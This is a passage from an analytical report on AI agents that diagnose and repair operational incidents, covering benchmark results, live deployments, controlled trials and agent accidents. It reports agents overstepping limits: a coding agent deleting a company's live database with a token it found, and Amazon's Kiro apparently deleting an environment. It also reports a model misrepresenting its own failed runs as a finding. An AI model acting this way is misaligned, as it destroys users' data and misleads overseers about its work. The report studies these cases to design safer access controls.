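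| Claude Code, Qwen 3.5 Plus | 89.5% | 79.8% | 68.1% | 57.1% |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85.5% | 82.0% | 66.0% | 57.1% |
| AIQ, Qwen 3.5 Plus | 86.8% | 82.0% | 59.6% | 42.9% |
| TaskWeaver, Qwen 3.5 Plus | 79.6% | 68.9% | 39.4% | 33.3% |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.2% | 88.6% | 96.8% | 85.7% |

Every design in the table loses accuracy with Qwen as the chain gets longer, but ThinkDepth.ai shows no steady decline with Sonnet. The five-step percentages are all consistent with a sample of only 21 cases, so that column is unreliable, though the 31-point gap at four steps is hard to dismiss.

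At two steps, Sonnet's lead over Qwen is less than 3 points, and it costs 22 times as much. Over all 500 cases, Sonnet cost $4.43 more per case and got 10.8 more diagnoses right per hundred, or about $41 for each additional correct diagnosis. That is cheap for a shop losing 6% of its evening checkouts but expensive for a company with thousands of minor alerts a day, which might start with the cheaper model and call the stronger one only if an engineer rejects the first diagnosis. These are list prices from February 2026.

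Published token counts vary widely, so a team should measure its own agent's use. The top three designs in Lu and colleagues' study used about 1.5 to 1.7 million tokens per case. In Huang and colleagues' tests, general agents used an average of 112,000 tokens and took a little over five minutes. At that speed, an agent that started at the shop's 20:05 alert would report at about 20:10, just before the runbook stopped and paged the engineer.

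An agent can name the right service and still misreport how the fault spread. Lu and colleagues compared the route that the agent reported for each fault with a route that people had checked. They scored the links between services with F1, which is 1 only if the agent reports every true link and no false ones. Even in runs that named the right service, no configuration averaged more than 0.67. In those runs, ThinkDepth.ai scored 0.66 with Qwen and 0.67 with Sonnet, so the stronger model found more causes but was hardly better at explaining those it found. If the agent correctly blames fraud-check but wrongly reports that the trouble reached payments through the bank, an engineer who checks the bank first will find nothing wrong there and may reject a correct diagnosis.

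### How a diagnosis goes wrong

To find out why agents blame the wrong service, two members of the Lu et al. team read all 154 failed runs of ThinkDepth.ai and labelled the errors in each. A run could contain several errors.

| Error | Share of 104 failed runs with Qwen 3.5 Plus | Share of 50 failed runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Misread what a signal meant, reversing caller and callee | 61.5% | 86.0% |
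| Blamed the loudest victim | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| Read silence as health | 44.2% | 30.0% |
| Kept an early hypothesis despite later evidence | 34.6% | 28.0% |
| Made no comparison with a healthy period | 51.9% | 26.0% |
| Never tested the claimed link between two services | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Never checked a specific resource by name | 63.5% | 34.0% |
| Invented a state that was not on the permitted list | 20.2% | 82.0% |

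These percentages are shares of each model's failures, and Sonnet failed less than half as often as Qwen. Sonnet reversed caller and callee in fewer runs (43, compared with 64 for Qwen), even though this error made up a larger share of its failures.

The reversal is easy to make because a timeout usually appears in the log of the service that was waiting. At the shop, a fault in fraud-check appears in the payments log as a timed-out request. An agent that reverses cause and effect decides that a fault in payments is causing the problem in fraud-check, and it might then restart payments. The checks that Lu and colleagues later added to the agents reduced many of the other errors but did not significantly reduce this one.

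At the shop, the failure is most visible in checkout, which raised the alert and shows customers an error page. Fraud-check, the actual cause, may log far fewer errors, since most of its requests are waiting in a queue. An agent that ranks services by number of errors would then put fraud-check near the bottom. Huang and colleagues describe a similar mistake in a telecom system, where an agent blamed a network-error counter because it showed the largest jump. That counter was always noisy under load. The true cause was an overloaded processor in one container (a self-contained package that runs a program), but the processor's reading had changed much less in absolute terms.

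People make this mistake too. Huang and colleagues report that an on-call engineer at a large cloud provider saw the number of active database sessions drop from 391 to 52 and concluded that the database was closing its connections. Half an hour later a colleague reported that fixing the database had not helped. Processor use in a related container had risen from 1.6% to 98%, and restarting that container ended the incident. This closely resembles the shop, where the database also appears to be at fault but is healthy.

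Reading silence as health means taking a flat line, a low number or missing data as a sign that all is well. With only ten connections, fraud-check completes fewer requests than usual, so it may also report fewer. An agent looking for a rise in errors could then rule the service out, even though the low count is a symptom. Comparing completed requests with the same hour the day before would reveal the drop. An agent can therefore misread silence because it has no baseline, and code can prevent much of this by including yesterday's figure with today's in every result from the metrics tool.

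An early hypothesis is hardest to drop when it sounds sensible. For example, an agent might blame the database for fraud-check's timeouts, then find that the database is healthy and its load has fallen. The agent should drop the hypothesis, but it may instead decide that the load fell because the database is refusing connections.

Riddell and colleagues found the same habit in their much weaker models. They had GPT-5 look for 16 kinds of reasoning failure in 3,073 runs, and two of the researchers checked 30 of its judgements. When a model settled on one idea too early, repeated itself, picked evidence arbitrarily or failed to revise a refuted claim, the run was at least 45% less likely to end in a correct answer than runs without that failure. This is a correlation, and a difficult fault could cause both the poor reasoning and the wrong answer.

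Code can catch some of these errors without a better model. If the shop gives the agent a list of permitted fault types, code can reject any report that uses a type outside the list, which would catch the most lopsided error in the table. Code could also reject a report that blames a link between two services unless the agent has queried the calls between them, though it can't check whether the agent understood what it read.

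The stronger model, Sonnet, gained most in understanding, where the agent has to follow up a result that contains useful evidence. Sonnet acted on at least part of the previous result in 54.3% of its rounds, compared with 24.9% for Qwen. Sonnet also looked up a named resource, such as one service's memory or connection pool, in 82.8% of its runs. Qwen did so in 16.6% and spent more of its time searching logs and request records. For faults in such resources, accuracy was 94% with Sonnet and 75% with Qwen. For faults in web requests, it was 87% with Sonnet and 88% with Qwen. The shop's shortage of connections is probably closer to a resource fault, because somebody has to look at fraud-check's own connection count to see it.

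### Newer models on unfamiliar systems

Progress on OpenRCA has been quick. When its creators introduced it in 2024, the best model solved about 11% of the cases. In tests from August 2026, Huang and colleagues ran Codex on the most recent fifth of each part of the collection, and it solved 44.9% of those cases with GPT-5.5 and 46.1% with GLM-5.2. The comparison with 2024 is rough because the newer tests left out the other cases. GLM-5.2 is open, so a company can run it on its own machines, which Riddell and colleagues thought was necessary for confidential logs. The low scores in their tests are therefore a poor guide to what open models can do now. Stronger models than any of these have appeared since and would probably do better.

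Even so, the best general agent in those tests was wrong about half the time. Huang and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliarity with the system, and compare the agent to a capable engineer in the first week of a new job. For example, the agent had no way to tell from the telecom data that one counter was always noisy. To supply such knowledge, they built OpsHarness, software that wraps a general agent and collects lessons from its past diagnoses after an engineer has confirmed the real cause. Before adopting a lesson, OpsHarness reruns old cases to check that the lesson improves diagnosis in the cases it came from without making it worse in others.

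Average accuracy across four models rose from 36.1% to 59.0%, and GPT-5.5's rose from 51.2% to 66.0%. Checking each lesson was essential. After twelve rounds of learning, agents with checked lessons got 83% of the latest cases right, compared with 43% for agents that learned nothing and 33% for agents that adopted lessons without the full check. After missing several network faults, one agent adopted an unchecked lesson to give them more weight, and it then began to blame the network for processor and memory faults. Pasting three similar past cases into the prompt instead raised average accuracy by only 2.3 points and lowered GPT-5.5's score.

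Huang and colleagues designed OpsHarness, so an independent test would be stronger evidence, but other work also supports the idea that familiarity matters. Lu and colleagues also ran ThinkDepth.ai on 400 incidents from an online-shopping system, using the model Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. It averaged 43.5%, far below the 79.2% and 90.0% it had reached on Train Ticket with other models. Both the model and the system changed, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to either one. Still, an operations team can't assume that its own agent will match the 79% reported in a study.

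In the same test, Lu and colleagues ran every incident five times. On average, 43.5% of the runs were correct, but at least one of the five was correct in 62.3% of the incidents. For many incidents, then, the agent found the cause on some attempts but not on others. The shop could run its agent several times and treat disagreement as a warning, but somebody would still have to work out which answer was correct.

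Some failures may have no findable cause in the data. Huang and colleagues sampled cases that OpsHarness got wrong because the records were too tangled to show a pattern. For more than 75% of them, human operators could not find the cause either. An agent that must always name a cause will name one even in these cases. The shop should let its agent report that it has not found the cause and list what it has ruled out.

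There is also evidence on the newest models from another kind of open-ended work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capability, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the previous versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement.

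Diagnosing a fault has elements of both. The agent has to decide where to look, but there is a definite answer at the end, and much of the work is analysing data. The scores from Epoch therefore can't be converted into a rate of correct diagnoses. However, one of the mistakes could easily happen in operations. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. At the shop, an agent might search the logs for "fraudcheck" without the hyphen, find nothing, and report that fraud-check had logged no errors all evening. To notice the mistake, the engineer would need to see the query as well as the conclusion.

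## What live deployments and accidents have shown

Benchmarks test agents on recorded or deliberately introduced faults. Some companies have reported how agents perform in live systems, where a wrong write action affects real customers. These reports are more relevant to the online shop, but most describe the company's own system or product, and few compare the agent with anything else.

### Agents that repair a network

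Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes a group of agents that diagnose and repair faults in a cloud provider's network. Malik works at Microsoft Azure Networking, though the paper doesn't name the provider. Four agents divide the job:

1. The intake agent classifies the incident and decides whether the system is able to handle it.
2. The planning agent picks the likeliest cause and writes a plan, with tests for success and conditions for giving up.
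3. The execution agent records the state of the device, makes the changes one at a time and checks each result.
4. The verification agent runs health checks, watches for a relapse and undoes the repair if the checks fail.

The plans draw on playbooks, which set out the preconditions and steps that engineers used in similar incidents. Code checks every plan before it runs.

Authorization has several layers. Each agent has its own identity and permissions. Software sorts actions by risk, from read-only to destructive, and restricts each agent to certain data centres or types of device. It also caps how often agents act and how many devices they change at once. For each repair, the software estimates the blast radius, the most damage the repair could do if it were wrong. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the software blocks the repair and calls a person.

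How much the agents may do alone depends on the type of incident:

| Level | Name | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Advisory | The agent suggests an action and a person carries it out |
| 1 | Supervised | The agent acts after a person approves |
| 2 | Monitored | The agent acts alone and a person reviews the action afterwards |
| 3 | Autonomous | The agent acts without a person in approved categories |
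| 4 | Self-improving | The agent can also revise its own procedures |

Agents move up a level after a sustained period of good results. If failures in one category pass a threshold, a circuit breaker (a rule that automatically withdraws automation) moves the agent back down for that category.

Malik reports that the agents resolved more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without human help, and that repairs took minutes instead of hours. The agents took unnecessary action in fewer than 5% of cases, customers noticed none of these mistakes, and there were no critical incidents.

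All of these results lack a denominator. The 90% applies only to the categories the system supports, and Malik doesn't give their share of all incidents. If they made up a fifth, the agents would resolve about 18% of the total. An error rate of 5% could mean 50 unnecessary changes in 1,000 repairs or 5,000 in 100,000. That rate also leaves out wrong repairs to real faults, although Malik's criteria for promoting an agent count both kinds of error.

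Malik does not define a critical incident either, and having none means little without the number of repairs. When an event has not happened in a series of trials, three divided by the number of trials gives a rough upper limit on its true rate, with 95% confidence. That limit is about 1% after 300 repairs without a critical incident, and about 0.001% after 300,000.

There is also no control group. The agents handled the incidents that engineers understood best, and people may also have repaired those faster than average. A fairer test would compare the agents with a script that follows the same playbooks.

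### Agents that leave the repair to people

*KRCA* (2026) describes a diagnosis system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, that handled more than 2,000 alerts a day between October 2025 and March 2026. The engineers responsible for the affected services later established the true cause of 483 emergencies from that period. The system had named both the right service and the right type of failure in 82% of them, so it was wrong about at least one of these in about 87 emergencies.

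Being right four times out of five is far better than the best general agents did in the tests by Huang and colleagues, but Kuaishou built its system for its own services. The emergencies may also have been easier than the test cases, or the system's answers may have influenced the engineers who later settled the cause. Finding a cause previously took 52 minutes on average, so the system could save a lot of time if engineers quickly recognise its wrong diagnoses.

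*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes a 17-week study of eight on-call engineers at Amazon, covering 232 tickets. When a ticket arrived, an agent looked up the runbook, searched the logs and posted its advice, but the engineers made all the decisions. The agent typically posted its first comment after 36 seconds and cost about one cent per incident.

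The times taken to resolve automatic alerts do not show a clear benefit from the agent. The average was 2.7 days in the first week, 12.9 in the third and 0.7 in the eighth. During the second phase, when another agent also suggested improvements to the runbook, the weekly average moved between about 1 and 9 days without a steady trend. Across all the alert tickets, the average calculated from the published figures was 4.2 days in the first phase and 4.7 in the second. D'Antonio and Xie had no control group, and they regretted not measuring the time to diagnosis, since many other things affect how long a ticket stays open. The engineers liked the agent and wanted to keep it.

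Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* (2026) describes a failure much like the shop's, in which a database query used up the available connections. The company's agent found the cause in 8 minutes, while the on-call team took 28. Grafana Labs sells the agent and chose the incident, so the comparison shows that an agent can be faster but not how often it is. A model had written the faulty query, which had passed automated tests and a human review.

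### Trials with and without an agent

Controlled trials of people working with an investigating agent come mainly from security, where analysts sort through alerts to find real attacks. The best of them is a randomized trial of Microsoft's own agent for phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or install harmful software. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, recruited 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft. Each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Chance decided which analysts worked in which way:

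- 52 worked without the agent.
- 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email and a short reason for it.
- 59 received the emails in the agent's order, with suspected phishing first, but did not know that an agent was involved.

Bono reports that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it. Their F1 score, which drops with both missed emails and false alarms, rose from 0.53 to 0.93.

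Bono calculated part of this gain instead of measuring it. In the real product, the agent closes every email it considers harmless, and analysts see only the rest. Analysts in the trial reviewed all 25 emails, so Bono combined their answers on the emails the agent had flagged with the agent's verdicts on the others. Skipping the unflagged emails accounted for 83% of the gain. When analysts who saw the verdicts reviewed the whole queue, they took 11% less time than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

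The gain of 6.5 times also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. It made none on the 93 emails in Bono's collection, but only 11 of those were malicious. In Microsoft's larger internal samples, about 80% of the agent's alarms were correct, and it caught about 80% of malicious emails. Bono calculates that the gain at that accuracy would be 5.0 times, or 3.1 times if one email in five is malicious. Analysts with the less accurate agent would catch 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for the control group. That difference could also be due to chance, so the agent's clear benefits were saved time and fewer false alarms.

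False verdicts from the agent also led analysts to miss more malicious emails. Bono deliberately gave some malicious emails a "harmless" verdict, and analysts who saw that verdict missed 46% of them, compared with 17% in the control group.

A second study tested an agent that investigates security alerts. Dropzone AI (2025), which sells the agent, ran the study with the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, and called it "independent". The 148 participants worked on simulated alerts, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025). One scenario involved Amazon's file storage and the other Microsoft's sign-in service. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* reports accuracy as the share of participants who correctly decided whether the case needed further action.

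Microsoft tested Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security work, with 149 novices. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, treats the trial cautiously because it was unblinded and Microsoft was evaluating its own product.

| Trial | Participants | Speed with AI | Accuracy with AI | Interested party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
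| Bono, phishing agent | 167 professionals | 3.1 to 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per minute | F1 of 0.77 to 0.93, against 0.53 | Microsoft ran it on its own product |
| Dropzone AI, storage alert | 148 across both scenarios | 45% faster | 97%, against 68% | The seller was a partner in the study |
| Dropzone AI, sign-in alert | Same group | 61% faster | 85%, against 63% | Same |
| Microsoft's Security Copilot trial | 149 novices | 25.9% faster | 7% higher | Microsoft ran it on its own product |

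The results all favour AI, and random assignment makes Bono's much stronger evidence than a customer's testimonial. But every trial involved a company that sells the product. The participants also worked on prepared cases, where a wrong answer harmed nobody. Deciding whether one email is malicious is a much narrower task than finding out why a checkout is failing.

Most studies inside working teams have observed people without a comparison group. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes researchers who worked as analysts in a security operations centre while they built an agent and watched colleagues use it. In one earlier study that the paper summarises, 45 analysts sent a model 3,090 queries over ten months, mostly for help interpreting evidence, and made the decisions themselves. In another, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, summaries that a model wrote alone often omitted critical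 details or contained errors.

There seems to be no comparable trial with on-call engineers handling live failures. *ARGUS* (2026), which describes an agent for finding faults, relies on interviews with six on-call engineers who read the agent's reports on faults introduced in a test system. Interviews can establish whether engineers find the reports useful, but a team would have to measure how much time the reports save.

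### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database), Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. PocketOS's founder and Railway, which hosted the database, have each published an account.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the account of Crane, the company's founder. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when a credential failed to match. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume hosted at Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that authorises a program much as a password authorises a person, and found one in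 an unrelated file. It then sent Railway a single deletion request, which erased the volume and the live database on it in nine seconds.

Reports differ on which credential the agent used, but the two first-hand accounts are compatible. Crane says the token's purpose was to add and remove web domains. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes a long-lived token with permission to access everything in the customer's account.

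Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane writes that every Railway token had full permissions and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including tokens for a single project, but concedes that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Even a project token might not have prevented the deletion if it covered the live database. A token that could only change domains would have prevented it, but Abdelwahab's list has no such type.

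Railway, a hosting company, kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours in case the customer had made a mistake, but it immediately deleted volumes when the request came through its API, the interface that programs use. That left only the agent's instructions as a safeguard. According to the agent's later explanation, those instructions prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. Read literally, that rule would not cover a request to a hosting company, because Git is software for tracking changes to code.

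Crane treats the explanation as a confession because the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed. A model produces such an explanation afterwards, in reply to a question. The explanation may not reflect what led to the action, so the deletion request itself is better evidence.

The recovery took about three days. The volume's backups disappeared with it, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and rebuilt bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while its clients' customers were arriving to collect their cars. Crane blames Railway for storing the backups in the volume they were meant to protect. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps copies elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data, apparently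 in full, by 27 April. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that deletions through the API would now also wait 48 hours.

The agent in the accident deleted the database by running commands with a token it had found, not with a tool provided for that purpose. The shop's list of seven tools restricts its agent only if the agent can't do the same, for example by running commands on a machine that holds an administrator's password.

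### An outage at Amazon Web Services

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers could not use the system for 13 hours. This account comes from the Financial Times, as summarised by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The Financial Times relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, and Amazon has not published its internal report.

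Amazon replied with a post that blamed "user error", not AI. It said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. It attributed the interruption to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and said the same could have happened with any tool or by hand. In other replies reported by The Decoder, Amazon said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

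Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame the permissions, and outsiders cannot question the Financial Times's unnamed sources. But the two accounts conflict less than Amazon's reply suggests. If the Financial Times is right about what Kiro did, the outage required both an agent that chose a drastic change and a role that allowed it. A narrower role would have stopped the change whether a person or an agent had chosen it. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no comparison of mistake rates with and without them.

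The accounts also disagree about a second outage. The Financial Times reported at least two outages. Amazon said in its post that the claim that a second event affected its cloud was "entirely false", whereas The Decoder reports a narrower denial, that the second incident did not affect a service customers use. After the December outage, Amazon began requiring a second person's review for access to live systems.

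### Two reports that are hard to rely on

On 25 September 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project in 103 seconds. The source was a Reddit post that had since disappeared. Without the post or a record of the run, nobody can confirm what the developer asked for, what access the agent had or whether the files were recovered. If the figures are right, the agent deleted about 470 files a second, too fast for a person watching the screen to save most of them. Only a limit set beforehand, or a copy that the agent could not reach, would have helped.

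The other report was probably wrong about the cause. On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second series of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the edited programmes. Örn (2026) reported the same day, in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, that the broadcaster TV4 confirmed only a technical breakdown and knew nothing about an agent.

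TV4's programme director then blamed human error and a failed backup, and denied that an AI agent had acted independently. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, pointed out that this did not rule out AI altogether. Five days after the first report, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4's investigation had found no AI involvement. The raw footage survived, so Mastiff can edit the series again, and the premiere has moved from November to 2027. On present evidence, a person deleted files that had no working backup, so this should not count as an agent accident.

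Collections of accidents can repeat such mistakes from the news stories they draw on. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Cyera, which sells security software for AI systems, selected the cases because something had gone wrong. They may help explain how accidents happen, but they can't be used to calculate an accident rate because nobody knows how many runs ended without damage.

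Agents are also not the main cause of large failures. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, attributes the year's major outages mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. Some of those bugs could be in code written by a model, like the faulty query at Grafana Labs.

### Comparing the successes with the accidents

Model quality does not explain why only some of these agents did damage. The PocketOS agent ran on Anthropic's flagship model at the time. The agent that advised Amazon's engineers used Claude Sonnet 3.7, a much older and weaker model, but its mistakes could do little direct harm because it only posted comments on tickets.

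Access is a better explanation. In Malik's network, software confines each agent to certain devices and blocks repairs with a large blast radius. The PocketOS token was created for managing domains but could delete a live database, and the Amazon role had broader permissions than intended. Reversibility matters too. Malik requires every action to be reversible. This is easier for a router's settings than for a database because software can save a copy of the settings before each change. PocketOS got its data back only because Railway was able to recover it.

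The agents also did different types of work. Malik's followed playbooks for familiar incidents, and Bono's answered one narrow question about each email. The agent at PocketOS ran into an unexpected problem and devised its own fix. Freedom to improvise is useful in diagnosis but dangerous when the agent also holds powerful credentials.

These patterns come from a handful of cases, all known because someone publicized them. Companies with successful agents have a reason to publish, as does a founder who has just lost a database. A team whose agent has an overly powerful token but has never misused it has nothing to report, and a company whose well-restricted agent failed may prefer to keep quiet. The argument for narrow access therefore rests mostly on how the accidents happened. If the token had covered only domains, Railway would have refused the deletion request whatever the model did.

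Nobody can tell whether agents are worth using by weighing the successes against the accidents, because the successes are reported as percentages of incidents that a company chose to count, and the accidents as single events out of an unknown number of runs. The harm from one lost database can also outweigh the benefit of many small time savings.

Suppose an agent saves the shop's engineer 20 minutes on each of 300 alerts a year, or 100 hours, and that wrongly deleting a database would lose the shop 1,000 hours of work. One such accident every ten years, or one in 3,000 alerts, would cancel out the time saved. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate was lower, the shop would need about 9,000 alerts without an accident, which would take 30 years. The shop can't wait that long, but it can deny the agent the access needed to delete a database. An agent with only the four read tools, and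 no way to run other commands, could still save most of the 20 minutes, because finding the cause takes the engineer far longer than rolling back one change.

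## Keeping fixed procedures available alongside the agent

If the online shop's agent has read-only access, every repair has to come from a runbook or an engineer. Those repairs must also be possible when the agent is wrong, slow or unavailable. The shop therefore needs tools that people, scripts and the agent can all use, and a rule for deciding which of them responds to each alert.

### One set of tools for people, scripts and the agent

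Will Larson, in *Building an internal agent*, describes how a minor annoyance led the company Imprint to such an arrangement. Engineers there post pull requests (proposed code changes) in a Slack channel for review. People often forgot to mark requests that had been merged into the main code, so Larson gave the job to an agent. It read the last ten messages, looked up each request on GitHub and added a "merged" emoji to the finished ones.

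The agent sometimes marked a change that nobody had merged, and then nobody looked at it. Reviewers had to be able to trust the marks, so a few wrong ones made the marking useless.

Imprint's team then added a setting to the orchestration layer. By default, a model coordinates each workflow, but if an engineer changes the setting to "script", a reviewed Python program chooses the tool calls instead. The program gets the same tools, files and triggering event as the model, and it can call a model for a single step. Imprint still starts every workflow with the model and switches to code if the model proves too slow or unreliable. Claude Code can almost always write the script from the old prompt on the first attempt.

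Larson gives no error rates from before or after the change, so we can't tell from this case how much the design helped. Starting with the model is reasonable when a mistake only delays a code review, but the shop should not use the same method to find out whether a model rolls back the right service.

Malik's network system, described in the previous section, defines its shared tools more strictly. Each tool has a version number and a list of the inputs it accepts, the results it returns, the errors it can produce and the permissions it needs. Each is also marked as safe or unsafe to call again.

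At the shop, rollback would be a single function that the engineer runs from a command line, the runbook calls from code, and a model could request by name. If the function checks that the requested version exists, that check protects every caller. The engineer can also repeat any of the agent's queries exactly. Callers can share a function but have different permissions, so the engineer may fail over the database even though the agent may not. The engineer's commands must not pass through the agent's software, or they would stop working whenever it did.

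### Deciding who responds to an alert

The router is the part of the orchestration layer that assigns each alert. At the shop it can be ordinary code with three rules:

1. If a fixed procedure exists for the alert and its starting conditions hold, run the procedure.
2. If no procedure fits, start the agent with the read tools.
3. If a procedure fails after changing something, or the agent doesn't respond in time, page the engineer, who uses the tools directly.

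The easiest way to match an alert to a procedure is by name. At the Amazon team that D'Antonio and Xie studied, every automatic alarm had to link to a page of steps for that alarm, so following the link required no interpretation.

Matching is much harder when an incident arrives as a written description. *TSG Suggester* (Pan, Ravva and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of matching 314 real incidents at Microsoft to 112 troubleshooting guides. The best method put the guide the engineer had used in first place in 54.78% of cases and in the top five in 82.48%. Guides tend to describe remedies while incidents describe symptoms, so the two may share few words. Separate teams had also written nearly identical guides. Matching exact details, such as service names and error codes, added 6.43 percentage points to the share ranked first.

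An engineer can dismiss four wrong suggestions in seconds. Almost half the time, a router that automatically ran the top suggestion would have used a different guide from the one the engineer chose, although some of those guides might also have worked. Pan and colleagues tested only incidents with a recorded guide, so their results don't show how often the method would detect that no guide applies, which a router must do before it can send an alert to the agent.

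A router can make a false match, which runs a procedure that doesn't fit the alert, or a missed match, which sends the agent an alert that a procedure would have handled. El Yadouni and Li (2026), in *TraceCompiler*, consider a false match worse because it may carry out the wrong procedure, while a missed match only adds one agent run. Their router therefore requires a close match and sends everything else to the agent. They did not measure how often the router chose correctly, even though the procedure they tested ended in a request for money.

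Either mistake could happen at the shop. Suppose the checkout team had deployed a sound release at 19:30, shortly before the fraud-check fault. The runbook would roll it back, perhaps removing a security fix, and the errors would continue. A missed match could happen if somebody renamed the alert without updating the router. The alert for a bad checkout deployment would then go to the agent, which might need five minutes to reach a conclusion that the runbook would have acted on immediately. A missed match is the less harmful mistake only while the agent is limited to reading. If the agent could also restart services and roll back releases, a missed match might do just as much damage.

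Checks inside the procedure limit the harm from a false match. *PreAct* (Li, 2026) turns an agent's successful run on a phone or computer into a stored program. Before each step, the program checks that the screen looks as expected and returns control to the agent if it doesn't. Repeat runs took between a thirteenth and an eighth of the time the agent took. The shop's runbook could similarly check that the errors began within five minutes of the deployment, which would have spared the sound release. Returning control to the agent makes sense if the procedure has only read data. Once the procedure has changed something, the system may be in a state that nobody planned for, so an engineer should look at it before the agent continues.

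A procedure can also finish without solving the problem. Mao and colleagues point out that reaching the end of a troubleshooting guide may mean only that the fault is outside its scope. Li describes a program that failed to enter the name in a contact form but still pressed "Save", so it ran through every step without creating a contact. The shop's runbook should therefore include a check of the error rate after a rollback to determine whether it worked.

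### When the model is unavailable

A backup model from a second company may go down at the same time as the first. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down at once, which Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called unusual. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), the failures affected the APIs of Claude and Grok, and some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. OpenAI reported faults in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Xinhua does not mention OpenAI's API, so a team that could switch to it may have been unaffected. No public information confirmed a common cause.

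A second supplier is useful, but the last resort should work without a model. Malik's orchestration layer calls a person if an agent fails to respond within a set time. Procedures made only of code keep running during a model outage. A procedure that calls a model for one step needs a default, such as sending the engineer the raw logs if no summary arrives within 30 seconds.

With these rules, the shop would route three alerts as follows:

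| Alert | What the router finds | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 14:30, checkout errors | A checkout deployment at 14:27, just before the errors began | The runbook rolls it back, checks the error rate and informs the engineer |
| 20:05, checkout errors | No checkout deployment since yesterday | The agent investigates with the read tools, and the engineer decides whether to roll back fraud-check |
| 20:05, the same fault during a model outage | No checkout deployment, and no reply from the model | The engineer receives the list of recent changes that code collected, and uses the tools directly |

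The shop's original runbook would have restarted checkout in the second and third cases. The new routing omits that step because there is no evidence in those cases that checkout is at fault, and a restart takes five minutes and interrupts requests in progress.

### Turning a repeated investigation into code

If faulty connection limits keep causing alerts, the agent will work out the same answer from scratch each time. Malik (2026), in *Progressive Crystallization*, a July paper about the same network system, describes how to turn such investigations into fixed procedures. It defines three types of execution:

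| Type | What the model does | Tokens per run | Approximate reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-run | Investigates freely within set limits; a person approves write actions | 10,000 to 50,000 | 50% |
| Hybrid | Interprets, classifies or summarises at set steps | 1,000 to 5,000 | 90% |
| Deterministic | Nothing | 0 | 100% |

A procedure moves through these types in four stages:

1. **Discovery.** An unfamiliar incident goes to the agent, and the system records the full trace.
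2. **Capture.** If the repair succeeds, software extracts the ordered tool calls from the trace, along with the conditions that decided each branch. It works out which calls depend on earlier results, replaces details such as device names and times with inputs, and marks each point where a person gave approval.
3. **Promotion to hybrid.** The procedure needs at least 10 successful runs with no safety violations, and at least 90% of runs must follow the same sequence of actions. It must also pass tests generated from the successful traces, and no person may have overridden it recently. If the model always gives the same classification at a step, a rule replaces it. If its reasoning varies but the outcome is stable, a narrow prompt remains.
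4. **Promotion to deterministic.** The hybrid version needs at least 50 successful runs, and the model's classifications must be at least 99% consistent. The rules that replace the model must cover every input seen so far and pass all the tests without it. A person then reviews the code.

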